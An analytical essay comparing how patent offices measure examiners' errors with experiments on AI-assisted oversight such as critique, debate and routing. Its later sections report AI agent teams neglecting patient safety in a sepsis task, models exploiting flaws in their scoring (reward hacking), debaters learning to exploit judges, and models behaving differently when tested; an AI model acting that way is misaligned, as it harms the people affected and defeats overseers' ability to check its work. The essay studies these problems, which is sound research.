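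The gap between contested patents and the rest is similar in Europe. According to the EPO's *Quality Action Plan 2026*, the office settled 1,193 oppositions from January to May 2025. It revoked 29 percent of the patents, narrowed 42 percent and left 22 percent unchanged. Yet the office's own auditors found no problem affecting validity in about 89 percent of the grants they checked that year. Selection could explain much of the difference, because opponents challenge patents that stand in their way. They oppose 8.5 percent of patents in agriculture and food and 0.5 percent in digital technology, but this doesn't prove that examiners of digital inventions are more accurate.

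The success rate of appeals against refusals depends on which appeals are counted. The EPO reports that its appeal boards overturned the refusal and granted a patent in 6.2 percent of settled appeals in 2025, up from 4.3 percent in 2024. Settled appeals include those that ended without a decision on the merits. The boards decided 242 appeals on the merits and granted a patent in 41 of them, or 17 percent. Applicants appeal only about 8 percent of refusals, so neither figure measures how many refusals were wrong.

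### Giving two examiners the same application

Parallel examination can reveal errors without waiting for a challenger. Two examiners judge the same claim without seeing each other's work. If one allows it and the other rejects it, one of them must be wrong. If pairs of examiners disagree about a share *d* of claims, their average error rate is at least *d* / 2. For example, if they disagree about 30 of 100 claims, at least 30 of their 200 decisions are wrong, or 15 percent.

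The true rate may be much higher, because two examiners who both miss the angling magazine will agree. If both start from the same AI-ranked list, they may agree more often without being right more often, and an office that measured quality by agreement would record an improvement. User surveys have the same weakness. The share of EPO users who rated the consistency of examination good or very good rose from 59 to 73 percent between the last two surveys, but decisions can be consistent because examiners make the same mistakes.

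Neither the USPTO nor the EPO seems to publish how often its examiners would disagree in such a test. The closest substitutes are comparisons between offices, like those of Frakes and Wasserman, and the USPTO pilot in which quality reviewers repeated examiners' searches. The EPO's joint panels reviewed 36 files for each type of decision, which is too few to give an error rate. The attorneys also chose the files from random pools, and the panels on search reports did not look for missed prior art.

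### How an examiner can fail every review and still pass

The USPTO rates individual examiners mainly through reviews by their supervisors, who look for "clear errors". GAO describes how the office turns the reviews into a score:

error rate = reviews that find a clear error / all office actions the examiner issued that year

The top of this fraction covers only the work that a supervisor reviewed, while the bottom covers everything. An examiner passes with an error rate of up to 6.49 percent. The average examiner issues about 140 office actions a year, and supervisors must review at least eight. The table shows the score of an average examiner whose every reviewed office action contains a clear error:

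| Office actions reviewed, all with errors | Calculated error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.7% | Pass |
| 9 | 6.4% | Pass |
| 10 | 7.1% | Fail |

Fewer than 20 percent of examiners received ten or more reviews in a year, so most examiners with average output could not have failed, however bad their work was. The formula treats the 132 unreviewed office actions as correct. The test is even easier for faster examiners, since someone who issues 200 office actions fails only if a supervisor finds errors in 13.

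The formula also understates ordinary error rates. If 16 percent of an examiner's work is faulty, eight random reviews will find about 1.3 errors on average, which gives a score of 0.9 percent.

Supervisors can lower the score further. They may review any finished work, however it comes to their attention. One examiner told GAO that the supervisor lets examiners choose which work is reviewed, so this examiner takes care over those office actions. Some technology groups expect random selection, but the office doesn't require it. Supervisors may also leave an error out of the score and coach the examiner instead. Officials with experience of these reviews said supervisors usually do this the first time or two. The score also counts five errors in one office action as one.

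In fiscal year 2023, about 84 percent of examiners received one of the two quality ratings above "fully successful". The year before, the USPTO had made both ratings easier to get by raising the error rates it allows for them. Guidance from the USPTO's parent department reserves the highest rating for "rare, high-quality performance".

Coaching is a sensible response to a first mistake, and examiners might hide problems from a supervisor who punished every mistake. But a supervisor can coach an examiner and still record the error. The office agreed to re-evaluate its guidance on which work supervisors sample and which errors count.

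The obvious fix is to divide the number of errors by the number of office actions reviewed, so that eight errors in eight reviews give 100 percent. But eight reviews are too few to rate one person. An examiner with a true error rate of 16 percent has about a 25 percent chance of having no errors in eight random reviews (0.84⁸). The reviews would be more informative if the office picked them at random and pooled them across many examiners.

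A company could make the same mistake with AI-written code. If engineers review 10 changes out of 1,000 and find faults in 5, the company might report a fault rate of 0.5 percent when the sample suggests a rate nearer 50 percent.

### Random audits in the United States

The USPTO's quality assurance office avoids the denominator problem by drawing about 12,000 office actions a year from randomised lists and dividing the number of errors it finds by the number of actions it reviews. With a sample that large, chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than 0.7 percentage points.

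The way the USPTO reports the results can still mislead. In fiscal year 2023, the compliance rate for each of the four legal requirements was between 92 and 98 percent, but only 84 percent of the audited work met all four, so 16 percent failed at least one. An inventors' group told GAO that it understood compliance to be nearly 95 percent across the board, which could suggest that only about 5 percent of the work was faulty.

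In an invented sample of 100 office actions, eight fail the non-obviousness test, six the disclosure test, four the novelty test and two the eligibility test, so the separate compliance rates are 92, 94, 96 and 98 percent. If every error is in a different office action, 20 are faulty. If the errors overlap as much as possible, only 8 are. The separate rates don't distinguish these cases, so the office also has to report the joint rate, which is the share of office actions that pass all four tests.

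The USPTO calculates the joint rate but publishes it only in downloadable data, and had not set a goal for it. One official said that applicants saw diminishing benefits from pursuing perfect compliance, but applicants gain from wrongly granted patents. The office has since agreed to set a goal for the joint rate.

The 16 percent is not an estimate of the share of US patents that are invalid, because the auditors also check rejections and the office can sometimes correct a faulty allowance before the patent issues.

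Between October 2020 and May 2024, managers reopened 41 finished audits and changed the outcome for reasons other than technical mistakes. Of those results, 39 went from noncompliant to compliant. The records gave no reason for 30 of the 41 changes. The pattern looks bad because managers' bonuses depend partly on the compliance figures. However, the 39 changes would raise the compliance rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, since the office must have done about 44,000 audits in that time.

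Audits that find no error are rarely reopened, and they matter more than the ones that are. Under the office's policy, managers may withdraw an auditor's objection but generally can't add one that the auditor missed. The technology groups being audited rarely report a missed error either, since doing so would lower their own score. If auditors miss a quarter of faulty office actions and raise no false alarms, a measured error rate of 16 percent means a true rate of about 21 percent. The USPTO has agreed to recheck both audits that found errors and audits that found none.

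### Random audits in Europe, and the critics

The EPO's audit unit is part of the EPO but independent of the departments that examine applications. Software randomly selects searches and proposed grants after the examiners and their manager have finished work on them. Auditors check the selected work before the EPO sends it out, so the examiners can still correct mistakes. The 2025 results are based on 739 searches over two years and 1,035 grants over one year.

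| Audit result | Earlier year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with no finding affecting validity | 92.6% (2024) | 94.0% |
| Searches with overly strict objections | 11.5% (2023) | 8.5% |
| Grants with no finding affecting validity | 84.6% (2022) | 88.8% |
| Grants with novelty or obviousness judged wrongly | 9.5% (2022) | 6.6% |
| Grants with findings on added matter | 5.9% (2024) | 4.6% |

The EPO missed its target of keeping wrong judgements of novelty and obviousness in grants below 5 percent. Counting overly strict objections as errors is a good idea, because an office that counted only overly lenient decisions could improve its score by rejecting more applications. But the EPO describes randomly sampling only searches and proposed grants, so it depends heavily on appeals to check final refusals.

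Auditors found closer prior art than the examiners had in 2.8 percent of the 739 searches, or about 21. This is the most direct evidence either office publishes on missed documents. The rate is a minimum, because auditors can miss documents too. If they catch only half of these misses, the true figure is 5.6 percent.

Some of the EPO's largest users reject its claim that the quality of its work is high. Beat Weibel, the head of intellectual property at Siemens, started the Industry Patent Quality Charter in October 2022 out of concern that quality was falling. Kluwer Patent Blog's *Quality at the EPO* (2024) lists Ericsson, Nokia, Procter & Gamble and Qualcomm among the charter's signatories. Managing IP's *EPO under fire from staff reps amid IPQC criticisms* reports the group's claim that the office prioritizes granting patents quickly over full search and examination. The EPO's Central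 Staff Committee supported the group and urged management to stop "continuing to hope that progress in IT tools will solve the problems".

The EPO rejected most of these concerns in a letter described in Kluwer Patent Blog's *Deteriorating patent quality* (2023). JUVE Patent reported that management also called the group's proposals too vague, which Weibel disputes. In Wolters Kluwer's interview *Beat Weibel*, he said the group would turn to national governments because the office had declined to discuss the problems. According to the EPO's account of a meeting on 28 October, BusinessEurope, another industry group, was friendlier and welcomed the office's openness and the effect of having three examiners work on each search.

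The companies' complaint deserves attention, because applicants usually benefit from lenient examiners. But they also face other people's patents, and these accounts of their criticism contain no error rates to compare with the EPO's. The two sides could settle much of the argument by having searchers the companies trust look for prior art against a random sample of recent grants. If the searchers found closer documents in far more than 2.8 percent of cases, the EPO's auditors would be missing a lot.

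### Error rates as the AI tools arrived

Both offices' figures improved in the years when they introduced AI, but neither set of figures shows that AI was the cause.

If the USPTO audited about 12,000 office actions each year, the share that were noncompliant fell from roughly 23 percent in fiscal year 2020 to roughly 17 percent in fiscal year 2023. Similarity Search arrived in September 2022, the last month of the fiscal year, so it could have affected little more than the final year of that decline. More Like This Document came earlier, but so did longer examination times and new performance appraisals. The office could have used its audit data to separate these causes, but GAO found that it had not done so for the changes to search.

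GAO's compliance figures end in fiscal year 2023, two years before the USPTO made Similarity Search compulsory. Newer figures would be no easier to interpret, because the office has since changed workloads, training and staffing as well.

At the EPO, AI upgrades overlapped with the Active Search Division, a three-examiner arrangement that began in November 2023. The office introduced it across all searches, so there are none without it to compare against. The EPO credits this arrangement, not AI, for the 94 percent result, and the details fit that explanation somewhat better. Wrong assessments of novelty and obviousness in searches fell from 6.2 to 5.0 percent between 2024 and 2025, a drop that discussion among colleagues might produce. Better search tools should mainly reduce the number of missed documents, but the EPO describes that figure as maintained rather than improved.

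The improvement in grants began too early for the newest tools to have caused it. Grants without a validity problem have risen since 2022, and about two thirds of that rise had happened by 2024. The EPO Only gave PreSearch a language model that writes search queries in 2025. Patents granted in 2025 also rest mostly on older searches, because a standard examination takes about two years from the applicant's request.

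The share of grants without a validity problem rose from 87.3 percent in 2024 to 88.8 percent in 2025, but with about 1,000 grants audited each year, random sampling alone could easily produce a 1.5-point difference. The 4.2-point rise since 2022 is probably real if the earlier samples were about as large. The search figures are harder to compare because the office switched from a 12-month to a 24-month average in 2025, so the 2025 figure also covers searches from 2024.

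### A study that could measure AI's effect

To isolate the effect of an AI tool, an office would have to assign it to examiners at random. Workloads, training and the law would then affect examiners with and without the tool alike. The USPTO could briefly withdraw Similarity Search from a random set of examiners, but it would be easier to start with a tool that no examiner has yet.

The office could also stagger access, using a lottery to decide which groups of examiners get the tool in January, April or July. Everyone would have it by July, and until then the office could compare groups with and without it in the same months. The EPO plans to introduce its AI drafting tool gradually in 2026, so it would only need to draw lots for the order.

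Auditors would then judge a random sample of decisions without knowing which examiners had used the tool. At the USPTO, someone would have to remove the Similarity Search record from each file first. The auditors would also need to do their own searches with different tools. Otherwise, they might miss the same documents as the examiners and count a wrong grant as correct.

Auditors should record wrong grants and wrong rejections separately. Suppose that 100 decisions made without the tool include 10 wrong grants and 6 wrong rejections, and 100 made with it include 6 wrong grants and 10 wrong rejections. The total is 16 both times, even though the tool has made examiners stricter. The office should know about that change, whether it welcomes or regrets it.

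The number of decisions each group needs depends on how small an effect the office wants to detect. If the error rate is *p*₁ without the tool and *p*₂ with it, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent effect to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. For a fall from 16 to 14 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1204) / 0.0004, or about 5,000 decisions.

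| Fall in the error rate | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 16 to 12 percent | About 1,200 |
| From 16 to 14 percent | About 5,000 |
| From 16 to 15 percent | About 20,500 |

The USPTO already audits about 12,000 office actions a year, so it could look for a two-point fall within a year if the audits were thorough enough. The EPO would need a much larger audit, since the 1,035 grants in its audit would be too few to detect even a four-point fall.

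The study needs more decisions if access depends on the examiner's group. Examiners in the same group share habits and a supervisor, so 20 decisions from one group are less informative than 20 from different groups. The sample size from the formula must then be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of audited decisions per group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a group. With 20 decisions per group and an assumed correlation of 0.02, each side of the study needs about 6,900 decisions.

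The other complication is that auditors make mistakes too. If they notice only half of all errors, a true fall in the error rate from 16 to 14 percent looks like a fall from 8 to 7 percent. Detecting it takes about 10,900 decisions in each of the two samples being compared, even without the first complication. Paying for more careful auditors could therefore greatly reduce the number of decisions that need auditing.

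### What the USPTO's pilots measured

The USPTO often tries out changes in pilot programmes. GAO compared 14 of them with five practices for designing a good pilot:

| Practice | Followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set clear, measurable objectives | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan how to collect the data | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan how to analyse the data and evaluate the results | 8 | 4 | 2 |
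| Set criteria for whether to expand the pilot | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Communicate with those affected | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Only two of the 14 pilots followed all five practices. The USPTO was good at setting goals and collecting data but often had no criteria for deciding what to do with the results. One pilot, on electronic filing of chemical and biological structures, had been running since 2005. The office had no record of the pilot's data or evaluation because the officials who started it had left.

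The USPTO reasonably objected to one row of the table, saying that criteria for expansion didn't apply to some pilots because they were small trials it never meant to expand. GAO also based its ratings on questionnaire answers and documents from the office, without reviewing each pilot in depth.

GAO's five practices may even be too lenient because none expressly requires a comparison group, so a pilot could follow all five and still not show whether the change worked. For six pilots that sped up certain applications, the office collected figures such as the number and status of requests, which measure demand but not whether faster examination was as accurate. ASAP!, which opened after this audit and attracted few applicants, had the same limitation.

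The USPTO's research unit tests ideas in a controlled environment, but its 36 examiners are too few for a trial of AI's effect on errors. If half of them used a new tool, each examiner would have to issue about 280 office actions to reach 5,000 per group, which is two years' work for an average examiner. They are also senior, so they may notice a tool's mistakes more often than newcomers would. The unit could work out how to run the trial and train the auditors, but the decisions would have to come from ordinary examiners.

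## Experiments on AI-assisted oversight, and how far the patent comparison holds

Patent offices seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Researchers who study scalable oversight avoid this problem by giving reviewers questions with known answers. They can then compare people with and without AI help, or compare different kinds of help. But most participants work for only an hour or two and face few consequences for being wrong.

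### Four ways to help a weaker reviewer

Suppose an AI system has written a program that calculates medicine doses for children, and a hospital engineer has to approve it. An AI assistant could help in four main ways:

| Method | What goes in | What the AI produces | What the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | The program | A list of alleged faults | Whether each fault is real |
| Debate | The program and two opposing answers, "safe" and "unsafe" | Arguments from two AIs over several rounds | Which side is right |
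| Splitting | The program | Smaller questions, such as whether it converts pounds to kilograms correctly | The smaller questions, whose answers the AI then combines |
| Routing | Many programs | A verdict on each, with a confidence score | Only the programs with low scores |

Critique helps if recognising a fault is easier than finding it. The engineer might never notice that the program mixes up pounds and kilograms, but could confirm it in a minute once the assistant points to the line. If the assistant lists no faults, the program may still have some, just as a patent search can miss earlier inventions.

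In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue against each other. Each has a reason to expose the other's false statements, so the engineer only has to follow their arguments. But a skilled debater may win with a false one.

Splitting helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some parts will still need judgement, and that doubts about different parts can be correlated, which makes the answers hard to combine. Software can check the conversion to kilograms, but a person has to judge whether the test patients resemble real children. If they don't, several other answers may be wrong too.

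Routing saves the most labour because people never see the cases where the AI's confidence is high. It works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong and people do better than the AI on the cases they receive.

Patent offices already use versions of all four methods. A search report resembles a critique, an opposition resembles a debate, and matching a claim to the prior art element by element splits one question into several. The EPO's AI-autoclose procedure is a form of routing, because experts don't see the files it closes.

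### The first experiments

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided, which suggested that even simple help could work.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. Models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they reported some bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. Reporting an imaginary bug is like wrongly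 rejecting a patent application, and missing a real bug is like wrongly granting a patent, so adding a person to the critic reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

Developers seem wary of AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted 16.6 percent of code suggestions from AI and 56.5 percent of those from people. Adoption rates don't measure accuracy, because developers may ignore good advice from an AI or accept a colleague's advice just to avoid conflict. But the AI suggestions they adopted were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the human ones, so some of the wariness may be justified.

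The early debate experiments had mixed results, according to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate beat advice from a single AI when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters lacked that advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

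### Evidence or a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing and assistance together at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the same verdict.

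The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for several people voting without its help. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right 60.5 percent of the time and people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Sending only those sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. The table gives individual accuracy for three of the ten groups.

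| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Quotations without a verdict were the only format that significantly improved accuracy overall. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A group that saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate, did no better or worse than people without help, perhaps because the group ignored both.

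When people who saw the quotations voted on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Some of that gain may come from practice, since this group worked later and could include people from the earlier rounds. In a final round, practised people working without help individually judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent at the start. On the uncertain sentences, the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

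### A court with four minutes per case

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies an institution that resembles a patent office in many ways. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages. Only 6 percent of defendants in debt cases respond, so there is rarely an opponent to point out errors.

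The researchers checked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent the court should have reduced the amount. They also found that 32 percent had errors that called for an amended filing first. As in patent examination, most of these mistakes benefit the party who made the request.

The researchers' AI assistant finds and verifies relevant passages before writing a recommendation that cites them. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching through documents, where students using the assistant made up to 62 percent fewer errors.

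The assistant showed a recommendation, but a student could click through to the cited line in the file and check it against a specific rule, so the experiment does not necessarily conflict with the results of Jain and colleagues. The students also had more time than court staff, who might skip that check.

All the evidence was in the file, so a reviewer could find anything the assistant had missed by reading 55 pages. A patent examiner searching for the 2003 angling magazine has no fixed set of pages to read. The result therefore applies more to checks within one file, such as whether an applicant has added new matter, than to checks for novelty.

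### When people have little to add

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a much wider range of questions, including expert knowledge, long documents and deception. Routing barely helped. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9 percent of the time on its own and 69.3 percent with routing.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so even perfect routing between them would have reached just 77.8 percent accuracy. The actual routing fell far short of that because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

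The researchers also tested two kinds of help on 191 questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. The AI alone scored 37.7 percent. People were mostly accepting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong.

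The second kind of help split each question into parts. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 18 on very hard expert questions, but not at all on the three sets of questions about deception. The researchers suspect that the AI split those questions by the topic of the conversation instead of by whether someone in it was being deceptive. The question sets were small, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Still, a method that helps with ordinary questions may miss deception, which is what an overseer most needs to check for.

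Xu and colleagues' disappointing result fits a broader pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did well when people were better than the AI and poorly when they were worse.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers an explanation. Whether AI help improves the result depends on how accurate the AI is, how much its evidence overlaps with the person's, and how well the person combines the two. If a person treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both relied on the same evidence, the pair can do worse than the person alone. An examiner who reads the AI's list before searching runs this risk.

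### Debate and its judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct false beliefs about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate clearly did better, but random guessing would have scored 50 percent. The best result, a rise from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, came from combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to those of the more confident judges.

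AI judges gained less consistently. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. A company that replaced human judges with AI could therefore lose the benefit people got from debate.

Weak judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This improved on debate by 6.3 percent for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones. An agreed answer is easier to follow, but if the advisers share a mistake, the judge sees no disagreement that might reveal it.

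Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined what happens as the gap between the overseer and the overseen system grows. The study treats oversight as a game and gives each side an Elo score, as in chess. In the standard Elo formula, the weaker side's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where *D* is the gap between the scores. The chance is 50 percent with no gap, 24 percent with a gap of 200 points and 9 percent with a gap of 400. These scores depend on the game as well as on general ability, because past a certain level more intelligence no longer helps.

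The study compared four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in capability, but that chance fell in all four games as the system being overseen became stronger. Engels also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps independently worked 90 percent of the time, the whole chain would work 73 percent of the time.

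### Many agents, nobody in charge

Adding more AI reviewers may not help if each assumes that another is responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching that many cases in the test data would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

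With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of agents than for a single agent. For two other recent models, the gap was about 35 points. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety.

The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' advantage. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

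The score reflects a choice between two conflicting goals, so the teams that caught fewer cases also spent less money. But the researchers scored the single agents on the same goals, so the shift towards saving money came from working in a team. The study covered only Anthropic's models. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points and the three behaviours explained less.

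### How the experiments fit the patent evidence

Srinivasan and colleagues' result resembles the USPTO's trouble with its routing project, which was split among four deputy commissioners. The Inspector General called for a plan with named leaders, which is close to the remedy that worked for the AI teams. The three examiners who work on each EPO search might have the same problem unless one of them is clearly responsible for the whole search.

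The experiments also suggest that patent offices started with the safer kind of help. A similarity search shows documents without a conclusion, like the quotations that helped people in Jain and colleagues' study. The drafting tools that the USPTO plans and the EPO is testing would add reasoning and a conclusion, the format that led to over-reliance, so an office shouldn't assume that a drafting tool is safe because its search tool was. The effect could be weaker in an office, though, because examiners have hours for each case, while people in the experiment spent about four minutes on each sentence.

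The law students worked faster with AI, but examiners told the USPTO that its tools made examination take longer. This may be partly because the court's own attorneys and judges helped design their assistant, whereas the USPTO developed its search tool without consulting examiners. The task also matters, because a list of similar patents adds to what an examiner has to read, while a citation to a line in the file reduces what a reviewer has to read.

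The other conflict concerns skill. Choudhury and colleagues found that AI search helped people more when they had guidance from an expert, but Jain and colleagues found that practised people gained nothing from the AI's evidence. Both findings can be true, because practice taught people to search the web for evidence as the fact-checker did, which made its help redundant. But an expert in fishing tackle supplies knowledge the search tool lacks, such as the ordinary word for "a buoyant angling attractor".

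### What the laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments increased workloads to use up the time the AI saved. A court whose staff took 25.9 percent less time per case could give them 35 percent more cases (1 / 0.741 = 1.35), which would use up all the time saved. The gain in accuracy might then disappear. The promotion study by Frakes and Wasserman suggests that the amount of time reviewers have matters a great deal, so an experiment without quotas probably shows an assistant at its best.

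The experiments also don't follow people over their careers, whereas examiners may use the same tools for years and through several promotions. The last round of Jain and colleagues' study is a rare look at what happens as people gain experience, and it reversed one of the study's main results.

In most experiments, the producer of the work being checked doesn't adapt to the reviewer the way a patent applicant can. The sentences in the fact-checking study came from ordinary Gemini answers, which weren't written to get past a checker. In debate experiments, one AI argues for something false, but in most of them it doesn't learn from one judge to the next which arguments work. Carro and colleagues report that when researchers have trained debaters, the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

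AI errors are also unusually common in laboratory experiments. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on about 40 percent of the uncertain sentences. A reviewer whose assistant is wrong once in a hundred cases has much less reason to stay alert, and the experiments provide little evidence about how well that reviewer would do.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison between patent examination and AI oversight rests on four similarities: an expert producer, a hurried reviewer, evidence the reviewer can check, and a large volume of work. The similarity between hurried reviewers holds up well, and Los Angeles shows that hurried review isn't limited to patents. The other three similarities hold only in part.

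Inventors know more than examiners, but both are human, and the gap between them probably changes slowly. The gap between AI systems and their reviewers may grow with every new model, and Engels' results suggest that oversight becomes less reliable as that gap widens. Patent law gives the examiner a written claim, fixed legal tests and documents to compare the claim with, while a research plan or business strategy written by an AI may have nothing equivalent. A patent office can also predict roughly how many applications it will receive next year.

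Patent examination is an easier problem than checking AI output for three reasons. First, applicants and their attorneys are legally accountable. The USPTO reprimanded Brian Mitchell, for example. A company that uses AI may be liable for what the AI does, but the AI itself has no licence that can be revoked. Second, people can appeal and challenge patent decisions. Third, a wrong grant usually does its harm over years, which leaves time for somebody to object.

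A fourth difference is that mistakes in AI oversight can multiply. Thousands of inventors and attorneys write patent applications, while one AI model may write code for thousands of companies and repeat the same fault in each. Developers also use reviewers' verdicts to train models. A wrong grant produces one bad patent, but if a reviewer consistently approves a certain kind of bad answer during training, the model learns to give more answers of that kind.

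This is one reason to use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. Models trained this way were less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored.

AI oversight is easier than patent examination in one respect. Jain and colleagues ran repeated trials with their fact-checker to see how often the results agreed, whereas a patent office can't ask an inventor to invent the same lure 50 times. Developers can also test a model on problems with planted errors before anyone relies on it. However, a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use.

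### Lemley's case for cheap examination

A well-known defence of quick patent examination depends largely on harm being slow and errors being corrected later. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Lemley (2001) argued that the USPTO was right not to examine applications more thoroughly. Rational ignorance means choosing not to learn something because learning it would cost more than it is worth.

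Examiners then spent about 18 hours on each application. Lemley estimated that at most 2 percent of patents ever led to a lawsuit and that about 5 percent were either litigated or licensed for royalties. Nearly two thirds lapsed early because their owners stopped paying the fees. It hardly matters that the examiner missed the angling magazine unless the lit fishing lure sells, and in that case a competitor will have good reason to pay for a much longer search than any examiner could do.

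Lemley calculated that giving examiners twice as much time would raise the cost of obtaining patents by $1.52 billion a year. If the office granted 10 percent fewer patents as a result, the country would save $262 million, or 10 percent of the $2.62 billion it spent on patent lawsuits and licensing.

Lemley anticipated several objections. Some owners of bad patents demand payments just below the cost of going to court, and he estimated that extra examination could prevent at most $443 million of these payments a year. Courts had invalidated 46 percent of the litigated patents they ruled on. Even if doubling examination time had removed that share of disputed patents, it would have saved $1.21 billion on lawsuits and licences, still less than the extra examination would cost. But Lemley considered these savings separately, and together they come to $1.65 billion, which is more than that cost.

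Lemley accepted that delay is a problem, since courts took an average of 8.6 years after a patent was issued to settle whether it was valid. But longer examination would delay every application, including those that never matter.

### Replies to Lemley

Lemley had to guess how many bad patents extra examination time would prevent. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated the number from 3.9 million applications and concluded the opposite.

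| Effect of doubling examiners' time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Applicants' costs of obtaining a patent | Rise by half | Legal fees fall by $301 million a year |
| Total cost per year | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Total savings per year | $262 million | $904 million |

The newer estimates are better grounded, but their savings exceed the cost only because they include $301 million in lower legal fees. Without that amount, the savings would be $603 million, slightly less than the cost. Frakes and Wasserman expect legal fees to fall because examiners with more time need fewer rounds of argument with the applicant. However, neither calculation counts all the harm that bad patents do to competitors and customers. If that harm is substantial, it could easily outweigh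 the difference.

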